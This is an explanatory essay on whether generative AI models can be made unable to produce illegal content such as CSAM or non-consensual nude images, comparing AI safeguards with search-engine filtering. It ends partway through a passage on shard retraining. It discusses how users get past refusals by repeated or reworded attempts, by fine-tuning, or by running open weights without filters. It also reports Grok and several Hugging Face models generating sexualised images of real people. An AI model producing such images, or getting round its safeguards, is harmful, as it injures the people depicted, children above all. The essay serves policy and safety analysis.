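# Can a generative model be made unable to produce specific content? Technical limits and the search-engine comparison

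## What it means for a model to be unable to produce something

Generative AI models produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt, which is a request usually typed in ordinary language. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini write text, among other things, while Midjourney and Stable Diffusion make pictures. Some of what these models can produce is illegal, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and some infringes copyright or would help a person build a weapon. Lawmakers, rights holders and child-safety groups have therefore asked developers to make their models unable to produce such content. They often argue that AI companies should be able to do this because search engines already block illegal material.

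People disagree about whether this demand can be met. Some think a provider can block content much as a search engine does. Others think the developer can go further and remove the ability from the model. Sceptics doubt that any approach can be guaranteed to work. Part of the disagreement is over the word "cannot", which covers several different conditions. Telling them apart requires a rough understanding of how a model produces output.

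### How models generate text and images

A text model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which may hold around 50,000 of them. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = e^(y(v)/T) ÷ the sum of e^(y(u)/T) over all tokens u

Here y(v) is the score of token v, and T is a setting called temperature. The lower T is, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might have a probability of 40%, "sofa" 10% and "senator" close to 0% (the figures are illustrative). Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Always taking the most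 likely token removes this randomness, but *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that many commercial models use random draws and that customers who access a model through code can often choose the method themselves.

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a large collection of captioned pictures, add random noise to each until nothing else remains, and train a network to predict the noise. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the program generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise over dozens of steps, with the prompt guiding every step. The picture therefore depends on both the prompt and the starting noise, so repeating the prompt with fresh noise produces a different picture.

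A generative model learns numbers that capture regularities in its training examples, and it produces output by applying those regularities to new cases rather than by looking up an answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a diffusion model trained on photographs of cats, which can draw a cat that never existed. Models also memorise some of their training material, in the sense that they can reproduce it almost word for word or pixel for pixel. But they are useful mostly because they generalise, and generalisation makes it hard to ensure that a model cannot produce specific content, since it may be able to produce things that were absent from its training data.

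### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Each one sets the strength of a connection in the network, and anyone with a copy of the weights and the code to run them has, for practical purposes, the model.

Developers set the weights in stages. Most of the work is pre-training on a very large body of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, changing the same weights at a small fraction of the cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, and a developer might fine-tune one to refuse certain requests, but the same technique can also make a model worse.

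A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. The provider can see and log users' requests and the model's answers, close accounts, and fix a fault for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machine and alter. Some providers offer something in between, letting customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights. The most important distinction is whether the weights can be downloaded, because a developer cannot take a download back. Hosting sites may delete their copies, which deters casual users, but other copies keep working and their owners do not have to install updates.

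### Four places to intervene

To try to keep a model from producing some kind of content, a developer can change its training data, its weights, the checks around it, or who has access to it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes all four among its example safety measures (the text is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

| Where | What the developer does | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
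|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves unwanted material out before training (data filtering) | The gap goes out with the model, but users can train it further on data of their own |
| Weights | Fine-tunes the model to refuse, or applies one of the "unlearning" methods that try to make it behave as if it lacked some knowledge | Users can change the weights again |
| Checks around the model | Screens prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user | Users can run the model without the checks |
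| Access | Vets users, limits the number of requests, closes accounts, withholds the weights | The developer has given this control up |

Checks around the model are part of what engineers call the system, meaning the whole product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content screening. A company may be right that its chatbot never shows users a certain kind of image even though the model inside it produces such images, because a filter discards them.

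### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two aims that people often confuse in public discussion. Removal means making the model what it would have been if its developer had never trained it on certain data. Suppression means making unwanted output less likely, or hiding it, while what the model learned may remain in the weights.

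Removal in the strict sense requires the developer to delete the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch. The developer can't erase the data from the model like a row from a database, because nobody knows how to locate the contribution of one document or picture within the weights. Retraining wastes what the developer spent on the earlier training run. Cheaper methods retrain only in part or approximate the result, but researchers developed most of them for older, simpler models, and they do not carry over easily to generative ones.

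Removal also needs a definite target. A developer can delete a particular paper on virus design from a training set, but cannot delete knowledge of how to synthesise a toxic molecule in the same way, because it may be spread across thousands of texts, few of which would look suspicious alone. The developer has to decide what counts as part of that knowledge, and will remove either too little to prevent the output or so much that the model also loses unobjectionable abilities.

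Suppression includes refusal training, filters, and most of what researchers now publish as unlearning. It takless computation than retraining the model without the content, and it can target a concept as well as a list of files.

Deleting data and preventing a model from producing certain content are separate aims, and achieving one does not ensure the other. Suppose a developer deletes every document containing a person's phone number and retrains the model. The new model still contains information about what phone numbers look like, and it may generate that number. Conversely, a model that refuses to state the number may still have it in its weights. A developer could therefore comply with a rule requiring the deletion of data while breaking a rule requiring that some content never appear, or the reverse.

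### Impossible, improbable, blocked

Some programs are unable to produce certain outputs. An image classifier whose only answers are "cat" and "dog" will never answer "horse", and anyone can confirm this by reading the list of its possible answers. A generative model has no such list and could write more or less any text.

A text model gives every token some probability at every step, because the formula given earlier raises e to the power of each score, and the result is never exactly zero. Every finite text therefore has some probability overall. Training also discourages probabilities close to zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain that a model incurs a very large penalty when it gave almost no probability to a word that then appears, so training pushes it to spread a little probability over all words.

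The fact that a model could in principle produce a passage is not alarming by itself, since random typing could produce it too. If a passage is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 1%, the whole passage has a probability of 1 in 10^200, and nobody will ever see it by chance. How improbable the output is, and for which users, matters more than whether it is strictly possible.

Many services set some probabilities to exactly zero by discarding all but the most likely tokens before sampling the next one. This makes certain texts impossible, but only for a given prompt and setting. A different prompt produces different probabilities, and whoever runs an open-weight model chooses the setting. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) also proves, within a simplified theoretical framework, that for any behaviour a model shows with probability above zero,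 there are prompts that bring it out.

"Blocked in practice" means that the model can generate the content but something else keeps it from the user, such as a filter that discards the answer or a provider that has closed the user's account. Blocking can work very well, but only as long as the user has to go through the provider.

### Counting attempts

Most real cases fall under "improbable" or "blocked", so we need a way to measure how improbable an output is. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025), which studies leaving pictures of children out of training data, uses an approach from cryptography. It treats misuse as a game that the adversary wins by obtaining the forbidden output, and measures security by how many attempts a win takes.

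Let r be the probability that a single request succeeds. The request fails with probability 1 − r. If the requests are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)^n

The chance is at least α when the number of requests, n, satisfies n ≥ log(1 − α) ÷ log(1 − r). The values of r in the following table are illustrative and do not describe any actual model.

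| Success rate per request (r) | Requests for an even chance | Requests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 6.9 million | about 30 million |

If a model refuses four times out of five, a patient user gets past it in 14 tries. Even 30,000 tries need not be much of an obstacle, since one computer taking ten seconds per try would finish them in about three and a half days. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose how long an adversary should need, for example 20 years, and work backwards to the required r. At ten seconds per try, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so r would have to be below roughly 1 in 21 million. It would have to be lower still if the adversary had a hundred computers.

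For an open-weight model, the calculation has to include the time an adversary spends altering the model before making any request. Creţu and colleagues conclude that an effective defence would make that alteration take about as much work as training a model from scratch. The provider of a hosted model can also limit n directly, by capping the number of requests or closing an account after a few suspicious ones.

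Even a very low failure rate produces regular failures when a service handles enough requests. If a service answers 100 million requests a day and 1 in 10 million goes wrong, it should expect ten failures a day, and a day without any about once in 22,000 days, or sixty years. These numbers are again illustrative, but the order of magnitude is plausible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that deployed language models process billions of queries daily. Whether ten failures in 100 million answers is acceptable presumably depends on what the failures are.

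The formula assumes that r stays the same and that attempts are independent. Its predictions matched the observed counts when Hayes and colleagues sent a text model the same prompt 1,000 times for each of 250 passages. People trying to get round a safeguard break these assumptions, because they reword the request and keep what works. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability, so that the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ). They find that much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, which an average can hide. If 999 prompts in 1,000 never succeed and the remaining one succeeds 20% of the time, the average rate is 1 in 5,000, yet a user who has found that prompt needs only 14 tries for a 95% chance of success.

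The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers against current safeguards at about 50%, given ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, r would be about 7%. They probably were neither, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### Why testing cannot show absence

A single forbidden output proves that a model can produce it, but no number of clean outputs can prove that the model is unable to, because there are always more prompts to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, and an image model can combine each prompt with a practically unlimited number of starting noise patterns. Creţu and colleagues call enumerating these inputs infeasible.

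Testing can put an upper limit on r, the probability that a request produces the content. If r were 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 requests would avoid the content only 5% of the time, so after 3,000 clean answers a tester can be fairly confident that r is lower than that. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10 million the same way takes about 30 million clean answers. Jones and colleagues report that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries.

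A test can also miss content that a model is able to produce. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, a freely available research model, the opening of a passage from its training data. When the model always chose the most likely token, its continuation matched the original for 36 tokens and then diverged, so a conventional one-shot test would have concluded that the model does not reproduce the passage. With random sampling, the model reproduced the exact passage 16.2% of the time, so an ordinary user would need about six attempts on average to obtain it.

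Statistical extrapolation helps to some extent. Jones and colleagues use a small test to estimate how the highest risk from any query will grow as the number of queries increases. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, and an adversary who thinks of a new kind of prompt breaks that assumption. Any limit on r has the same weakness, since it holds only for the kinds of requests the testers thought to send.

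A mathematical proof that a model cannot produce something would remove the need to try every prompt. Creţu and colleagues judge that the theory of image models is not mature enough to supply one. For general-purpose models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that existing proof methods do not scale to large models and assume that the model will be used under the same conditions in which it was tested.

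## The case for treating AI like a search engine

Search engines have filtered their results for more than a decade, though nobody has proved that the filters catch all illegal material. People who want AI companies to follow this example think a provider should have to put the known safeguards in place, keep them up to date, and be held accountable if it doesn't, but should not have to prove that its system could never produce a forbidden picture. How demanding this standard would be, and how much good it would do, depends on what search engines actually do.

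### How a search engine filters

A search engine answers queries from an index it built beforehand. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. The engine uses these copies to build an index that lists the addresses of the pages containing each word, much like the index at the back of a book. When somebody types a query, the software looks up the words, ranks the matching pages and shows links to them. An address missing from the index can't appear in the results for any query, but anyone who knows the address can still visit the page.

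The simplest way to block something is therefore to delete its address from the index. A rights holder, a police force or a member of the public reports the address, and someone at the company checks it and removes the entry. For CSAM, the company doesn't have to wait for individual reports, because specialist organisations such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) compile lists of addresses where their analysts have found such material.

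A list of addresses misses a picture once someone uploads it elsewhere, so companies also check the pictures themselves. In hash matching, a program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each picture and looks for it among the hashes of pictures that analysts have already judged illegal. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compute hashes that stay nearly the same when someone shrinks or recompresses the picture. Hash matching recognises only pictures that someone has already catalogued. For new material, companies use classifiers, which estimate from a picture's content whether it belongs to a forbidden category.

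Besides keeping CSAM out of its index, Google also acts on the query, according to *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). When someone appears to be searching for CSAM, Google tries not to show sexual images of adults. When someone searches for adult pornography, it tries not to show ordinary pictures of children. It also tries not to suggest further searches for CSAM. In 21 regions, users see a warning box above the results when a classifier detects a query that combines something sexually explicit with a reference to a child.

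The box appeared on about 20 million queries a month between August 2024 and January 2025, or roughly 460 a minute. Some of those were false alarms, since a search for news about a court case can also trigger it.

### The measures of 2013

Much of this dates from a political campaign in Britain. In July 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, gave a speech attacking search companies for doing too little about child abuse images and demanding changes by October. Search Engine Land's *UK Prime Minister Attacks Google, Bing & Yahoo On Child Porn* reprinted the speech with a specialist's notes on the difficulties. Google and Microsoft announced their changes on 18 November. *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results* (Hui, 2013) reported that Google had adjusted its results for over 100,000 search terms so that they no longer linked to illegal content, and planned to extend the change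 to more than 150 languages. A further 13,000 terms would bring up warnings from Google and charities (Channel 4 News, 2013). The government's *Internet safety summit at Downing Street communique* recorded the measures as agreed action, so they rested on political pressure and the companies' consent rather than a new statute.

The government welcomed the measures even though nobody involved claimed that the filters were complete. The Independent quoted a Google statement that "no algorithm is perfect", and experts told Channel 4 News that the effect would be minimal.

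Google's *Progress update* (2025) states that the company reported and removed over one million addresses from its search index for CSAM in 2024, over 400,000 in the first half of the year and over 880,000 in the second. These figures measure Google's effort but not how much material it missed. A rise may mean that Google found a larger share of the material or that there was more to find.

### Whether blocking reduced the searches

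*Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect. Steel tracked the popularity on Google of 72 English search terms closely associated with CSAM and 100 terms for adult pornography from January 2011 to August 2014. The CSAM searches fell by 67% from July 2013, while the adult searches held steady. On Yandex, a Russian search engine that had introduced no comparable controls, searches for the same CSAM terms neither fell nor rose. This suggests that the drop on Google was not part of a general decline and that users had not moved to Yandex.

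The timing leaves some doubt about the cause of the fall. It began in July, when Cameron's demands made headlines, and the companies announced their measures only in November, although Steel dates their deployment to the middle of the year. Fear of getting caught may have reduced searches before the filters did. Steel describes the link as a strong correlation and acknowledges that users may have moved to file-sharing networks or to anonymous sites that search engines don't reach. A year after the changes, The Irish Times' *Child sexual abuse searches cut by Google changes* gave the same caveat, adding that most searches for such material took place on the "Dark Web". A fixed list of terms also misses people who switch to other terms, though that should have reduced the Yandex counts as well.

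Umbach and colleagues had access to Google's own logs, and several of them work for Google. In February 2025 the company reworded its warning in a group of countries to focus less on reporting illegal material and more on confidential help and the consequences of seeking such material. The researchers studied about 697,000 search sessions from nine of those countries and about 372,000 from five countries that never had a warning box. They measured how often users who made one query seeking CSAM made another in the same session, and compared how that rate changed in the two groups. The new wording reduced repeat queries by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). Users clicked through to a helpline or counselling service in 0.73% of sessions.

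The effect is modest, but it adds to whatever the old warning already achieved, which the study did not measure. Other evidence suggests that warnings deter some people. Umbach and colleagues describe randomised experiments in which a team led by Prichard built decoy websites and found that warnings discouraged some men from entering. For ethical reasons, the decoys advertised legal material featuring young-looking adults, so the result applies to CSAM only by analogy.

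Based on these studies, blocking and warnings probably reduced casual searching for abuse material on the largest search engines. Nobody has established whether they reduced the total amount that people viewed.

### Links that search engines must remove

Search engines also have legal duties beyond abuse imagery. In 2010 a Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, complained that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts, which had long been settled. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Google Spain* that a search engine is responsible for the personal data it handles in its results. On request, it must remove a link from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. This applies even if a newspaper published the page lawfully and may keep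 it online.

Lawyers call this delisting. The European Data Protection Board's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a guide for search companies, explains that the content stays on the publisher's site and may still appear in the same search engine under other search terms. A request needs one of six legal grounds, and the company can refuse it under one of five exceptions, most often freedom of expression and information. For example, an adult embarrassed by a forum post they wrote at 14 can usually get it delisted, but a senior official probably can't get an article about a recent corruption scandal removed from the results.

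US copyright law follows a similar pattern. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a search engine that links to pirated material avoids damages if, among other conditions, it promptly removes the link after the rights holder sends a proper notice. It doesn't have to search for infringing pages itself.

In both cases, the law requires a company to act on a particular item once the company knows about it. A pirated film may reappear at a new web address an hour later, and the rights holder has to send another notice. European courts and the US Congress accepted this limitation, preferring an incomplete remedy to none.

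### From search engines to AI providers

The argument for treating AI the same way starts from that tolerance of imperfection. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day to undress someone in a photograph, and a filter stops 95% of them (the numbers are illustrative). The filter spares 95,000 people a day, although 5,000 pictures still get through and anyone who wanted a guarantee will call it a failure. No legislator would excuse a search engine from filtering just because it could stop only 95%.

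A company that hosts an AI model is also better placed than a search engine to block content. A search engine links to pages that other people write and host, and those pages may change after it crawls them. Removing a link leaves the page online. The AI provider sees both the request and the answer, and if it discards a newly generated picture, there is no other copy for the user to find.

Google screens both its training data and the use of its AI products, and its *Progress update* describes these as parts of one child-safety programme. It takes many of its training datasets from sources that already have protections, including Google Search, and then runs hash matching and classifiers over the data again. In its AI products, it uses machine learning to identify prompts and uploads that seek abuse material, and it blocks exploitative outputs. Customers cannot switch off some of these filters.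 In 2024, hash matching caught more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM uploaded in users' prompts. Google also tests models before release with over 19,000 hostile prompts, and it evaluated more than 700,000 responses in 2024. It does not state how many of those responses failed, so the update is better evidence that a large company finds such checks practical than that they are effective.

The third step in the argument is that if blocking were technically infeasible, all providers with similar technology should fail in similar ways. When some refuse a plain request that others fulfil thousands of times, the difference is more likely due to what each company decided to build. The main evidence for this is two episodes from 2026.

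### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, users found that they could reply to someone's photograph on X, ask the Grok account to alter it, and have the result posted publicly. A new editing feature made this possible, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Many users asked for pictures of women in bikinis or with their clothes removed.

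In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 images that the Grok account had generated between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by content. A Google model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 gave matching proportions. Someone appeared in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed a person who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Of those that were replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster. Minimal attire is not illegal in itself, and these figures do not measure consent, but they make it unlikely that most users were editing pictures of themselves.

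Estimates of the total vary with what people counted. Researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day, or some 160,000 in the day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) estimated 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million, including images of men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group found that 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million. In the sample, 101 images probably showed children, which would correspond to about 23,000 overall. The newspaper and the campaign group both used AI models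 to sort the images, so their totals are approximate.

The company responded in stages. On 3 January, Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that the Grok account had posted about "lapses in safeguards". The same day, X's safety team held users responsible and threatened them with suspension. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X offered no change to the tool. On 9 January, X restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced "technological measures" against editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, along with location-based blocks, according to DW.

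AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13 and 14 January the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10%. Part of the drop may have come from the paywall, which changed who was using the tool, and part from users losing interest or becoming wary. But Grok's separate app and website offer a useful comparison, because the same company ran them in the same weeks without the new restrictions. AI Forensics found that users could still obtain images there that were far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity. On X, the New York Times observed that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

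Other companies' products behaved differently from the start. In February 2026 The Independent reported on a test in which Reuters repeatedly asked Grok to alter photographs of people, without requesting full nudity or sexual acts. Grok produced sexualised images in 29 cases in the second of two rounds. When Reuters gave identical or near-identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined, usually with a warning about non-consensual content. The test shows that the industry could at the time make products that refused straightforward requests, but it didn't measure how the three would respond to a user determined to get round their refusals.

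The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, makes this case most directly. CIR's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 requests to Grok from a single hour on 7 January and found that more than half used similar or repeated wording with no purpose except to undress or degrade someone. The sample probably overstates how repetitive the requests were, because CIR found them by searching for keywords. CIR argues that blocking the repeated phrases would have stopped much of the abuse without getting in the way of other users. It points out that ChatGPT and Google's image tool, Nano Banana, had seen far less visible abuse, and concludes that "even basic safeguards can have a substantive effect". CIR also expects users to look for ways round any filter, and wants companies to monitor for these and respond. Search companies have to do the same, since Steel found that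 about a fifth of the most popular CSAM search terms had changed between 2009 and 2014.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open-weight models, held over 2.9 million of them in July 2026. It also hosts 1.5 million "Spaces", small applications that let visitors try a model in the browser. Its rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the person shown.

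Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these applications in three ways in *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for AI Forensics. They first gathered the most popular Spaces in 14 categories and used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The few that checked the output mostly used a filter that comes free with Stable Diffusion, so cost can hardly explain why the others lacked one. However, some of the others may have had little need for a filter, and reading an application's code would not reveal whether the developer had trained the model to refuse.

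To address that gap, the researchers ran a second test. They identified the models behind the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces and gave each the same undisguised request to undress a woman in a photograph. They used an AI-generated photograph to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine models complied. The sample is small, and the two models that did not comply might have done so on another try.

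To learn what visitors wanted, the researchers then published image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. A language model classed 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its classifications by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor. Nothing in the Spaces' presentation invited such requests. Some visitors may have reworded a request after the error message and been counted more than once, but even with a generous allowance for that, sexual requests would still make up a large share.

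Bouchaud told WIRED that developers could choose whether to add safeguards and that many had not, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. He also argued that Hugging Face could filter prompts and outputs across the whole site. In a 5 August update on the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and flags those able to produce such images. It called this approach "technically feasible". The method resembles a search company checking pages before listing them. In a letter to Hugging Face dated 30 July, published on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), lawmakers had already raised concerns about "what if anything your company is doing" to protect women and children from exploitation.

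Because the models in this test are open-weight, checks on Hugging Face's site would not reach people who run their own copies. That weakens the argument, but the checks could still help because many people use whatever is easiest to find. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a supply chain for intimate deepfake videos that runs from tens of model developers and tens of distribution sites to thousands of people who modify the models, hundreds of applications and millions of users. Pressure on the few companies at the start could therefore affect many people further along. The 2013 measures followed the same logic, since Google and Microsoft could not take down the sites that carried abuse images but could make them harder to find.

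### Where the law already treats chatbots as search engines

In Britain, part of the comparison is already law. The Online Safety Act places duties on search services, and the regulator Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), dated 8 November, states that AI tools which enable a search of more than one website or database are "search services" under the Act. Its example is a tool that answers a health question with live results from medical advice sites and patient forums. Providers of such tools must assess the risk that users will meet harmful content, take proportionate measures against it, and make it easy to report illegal material. A company can meet the "proportionate" standard without proving that its tool will never show harmful content.

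However, Ofcom's reading depends on what the chatbot does and leaves out most of what makes generative AI new. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary from March, reports that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it deals with each user alone, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. It quotes Ofcom's statement on Grok that images a chatbot creates "without it searching the internet are not generally in scope". A chatbot that finds an illegal picture on the web and shows it to the user is therefore a search service with duties to prevent this, but one that generates a comparable picture from its own weights may have no such duties under the same provisions.

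Other parts of the Act fill some of the gap. Once a user posts a generated picture on a social network, the law treats it like any other post. A service that can generate pornography must also verify that its users are adults. In the Grok case, the Act therefore covered pictures on X, where others could see them. CIR complained that it did not appear to cover the same kind of picture when somebody made it privately on Grok's own website. According to RPC, Ofcom answered that it can act only on the harms the Act covers, and that extending its powers is up to the government and Parliament.

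## The case for taking the ability out of the model

A filter on X or Hugging Face doesn't change what the model can produce, and anyone who downloads a copy can run it without the filter. Some AI researchers and child-safety groups therefore want developers to change the model itself. They argue that a model that never learned to produce certain content needs no safeguards against it, so its developer doesn't have to keep blocklists current or watch for suspicious accounts, and can publish the weights without also releasing the ability.

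*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal method. It would remove as much of a model's hazardous ability as possible while doing little harm to its other abilities. The developer could still offer the full model to authorised users, for example in research and defence. The public version would stay safe even if people trained it further, which has proved the hardest condition to meet.

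### Leaving material out of the training data

Data filtering changes only the training set, and it works only as well as the developer's search for unwanted material. The best-documented example is LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned links to web images, parts of which were used to train Stable Diffusion.

LAION, the non-profit that compiled the collection, had filtered it for CSAM before releasing it. It had also used a classifier for sexual and other unsuitable content to give the pictures safety scores. LAION still called the collection uncurated and warned that filtering on these scores could not rule out harmful pictures.

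Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported many hundreds of instances of known CSAM in the collection. He combined hash matching with classifiers and a search for pictures resembling ones already identified, and also found new material that outside organisations confirmed. Some of the known material came from mainstream social media sites and popular adult video sites, according to *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, published by the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked.

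LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version eight months later. It compared its links with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and a Canadian child-protection centre, and with others from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found to be working. It then removed another 65 million pictures, about 1% of the total, because their safety score exceeded 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 and keyword filters had flagged their text. A stricter edition also leaves out most pornography, which brings the total removed to 3%.

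LAION is too confident in describing 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to material known to its partners, because it matched ordinary hashes, which miss altered copies of known pictures. The figure also excludes uncatalogued abuse images, some of which Thiel had found. LAION concludes more cautiously that current filters alone are not reliable enough for collections of this size, and that anyone building one should also use the lists kept by specialist organisations.

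Cleaning the data did not change models already trained on it. The Stanford researchers asked people holding copies of the collection to delete or clean them, and Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download. By September 2024 the company Runway had removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Copies that people had already downloaded kept working.

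It is also unclear how much the abuse images contributed to what these models can do. The Stanford report, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, acknowledges that the images may not have drastically changed the output, since a model can combine what it knows about sexual activity with what it knows about children. The report still considers some influence likely, and raises particular concern about repeated copies of the same picture, which reinforce a particular victim's likeness. That reinforcement is a strong reason to delete the pictures, but the passage suggests that deleting them would remove only part of the ability.

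Stability AI had already tried a broader filter in Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. It trained the model from scratch without any picture that had a LAION unsafe-content score of 0.1 or more, a far stricter limit than either cleaned edition of LAION-5B uses. The filter made explicit images harder to obtain, though testers still got some nudity. It also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained about the results. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the limit raised to 0.98. Many users kept using the older, less filtered models, and in late 2023 version 1.5 was still the most popular for making explicit images.

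OpenAI went further with GLIDE, an image generator it described in December 2021. It kept its main model private and released a smaller one, trained after filtering out pictures of people and many violent images and hate symbols. A model trained without pictures of people cannot draw them convincingly, so it is of little use for sexual images or fake photographs of politicians. The same limit rules out harmless images, such as a family at a picnic. GLIDE is probably the clearest success of data filtering in image generation, but few customers would accept this restriction in a general-purpose product.

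A narrower proposal would keep most of that generality. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-safety organisation Thorn wrote with companies including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Amazon's AI division, advises developers of open models to keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. A model can learn both subjects from lawful pictures and then combine them, which is called composition. If it learns only one of them, it has less to combine. A developer could drop the adult material and keep ordinary family photographs, or do the reverse.

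Thorn rates the expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two grades, because the separation would make both direct misuse and fine-tuning for misuse harder. It asks for "best efforts" and does not report a test of the idea. Creţu and colleagues have since tested the version that leaves out children, and sceptics cite their results. Thorn also advises developers of models that make people in pictures look younger to use no adult sexual content.

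For text, developers rarely have a list of known documents to match against, so they rely on keywords and classifiers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant material. But only 44% of what it flagged was relevant, and using it would have discarded more than 8% of the training data. A looser filter would remove fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones. When Shilov and colleagues tried, in a small experiment, to keep Spanish out of a model trained on children's stories, the benefit of filtering shrank quickly once even a small share of the Spanish stories got through.

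### Retraining, whole or in shards

If a developer finds unwanted material in the data after training, it can delete the material and train a new model. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning, because data that was not used in training cannot have affected the weights. The developer doesn't need to test the new model to establish this, provided it found every copy. Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because the guarantee covers only the deleted files, not what the model may infer from the rest.

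Cost is the main obstacle. A developer that received thousands of deletion requests could save money by handling them in batches, but it would still have to retrain a large model repeatedly. SISA, a scheme that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the work by dividing the training data into shards. The developer trains one model on each shard and combines the models' answers. To delete a document, it retrains only the model trained on that document, or drops that model.

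With S shards of equal size, deleting one document takes about 1/S of the work of full retraining. If k documents sit in randomly chosen shards, the expected number of models to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

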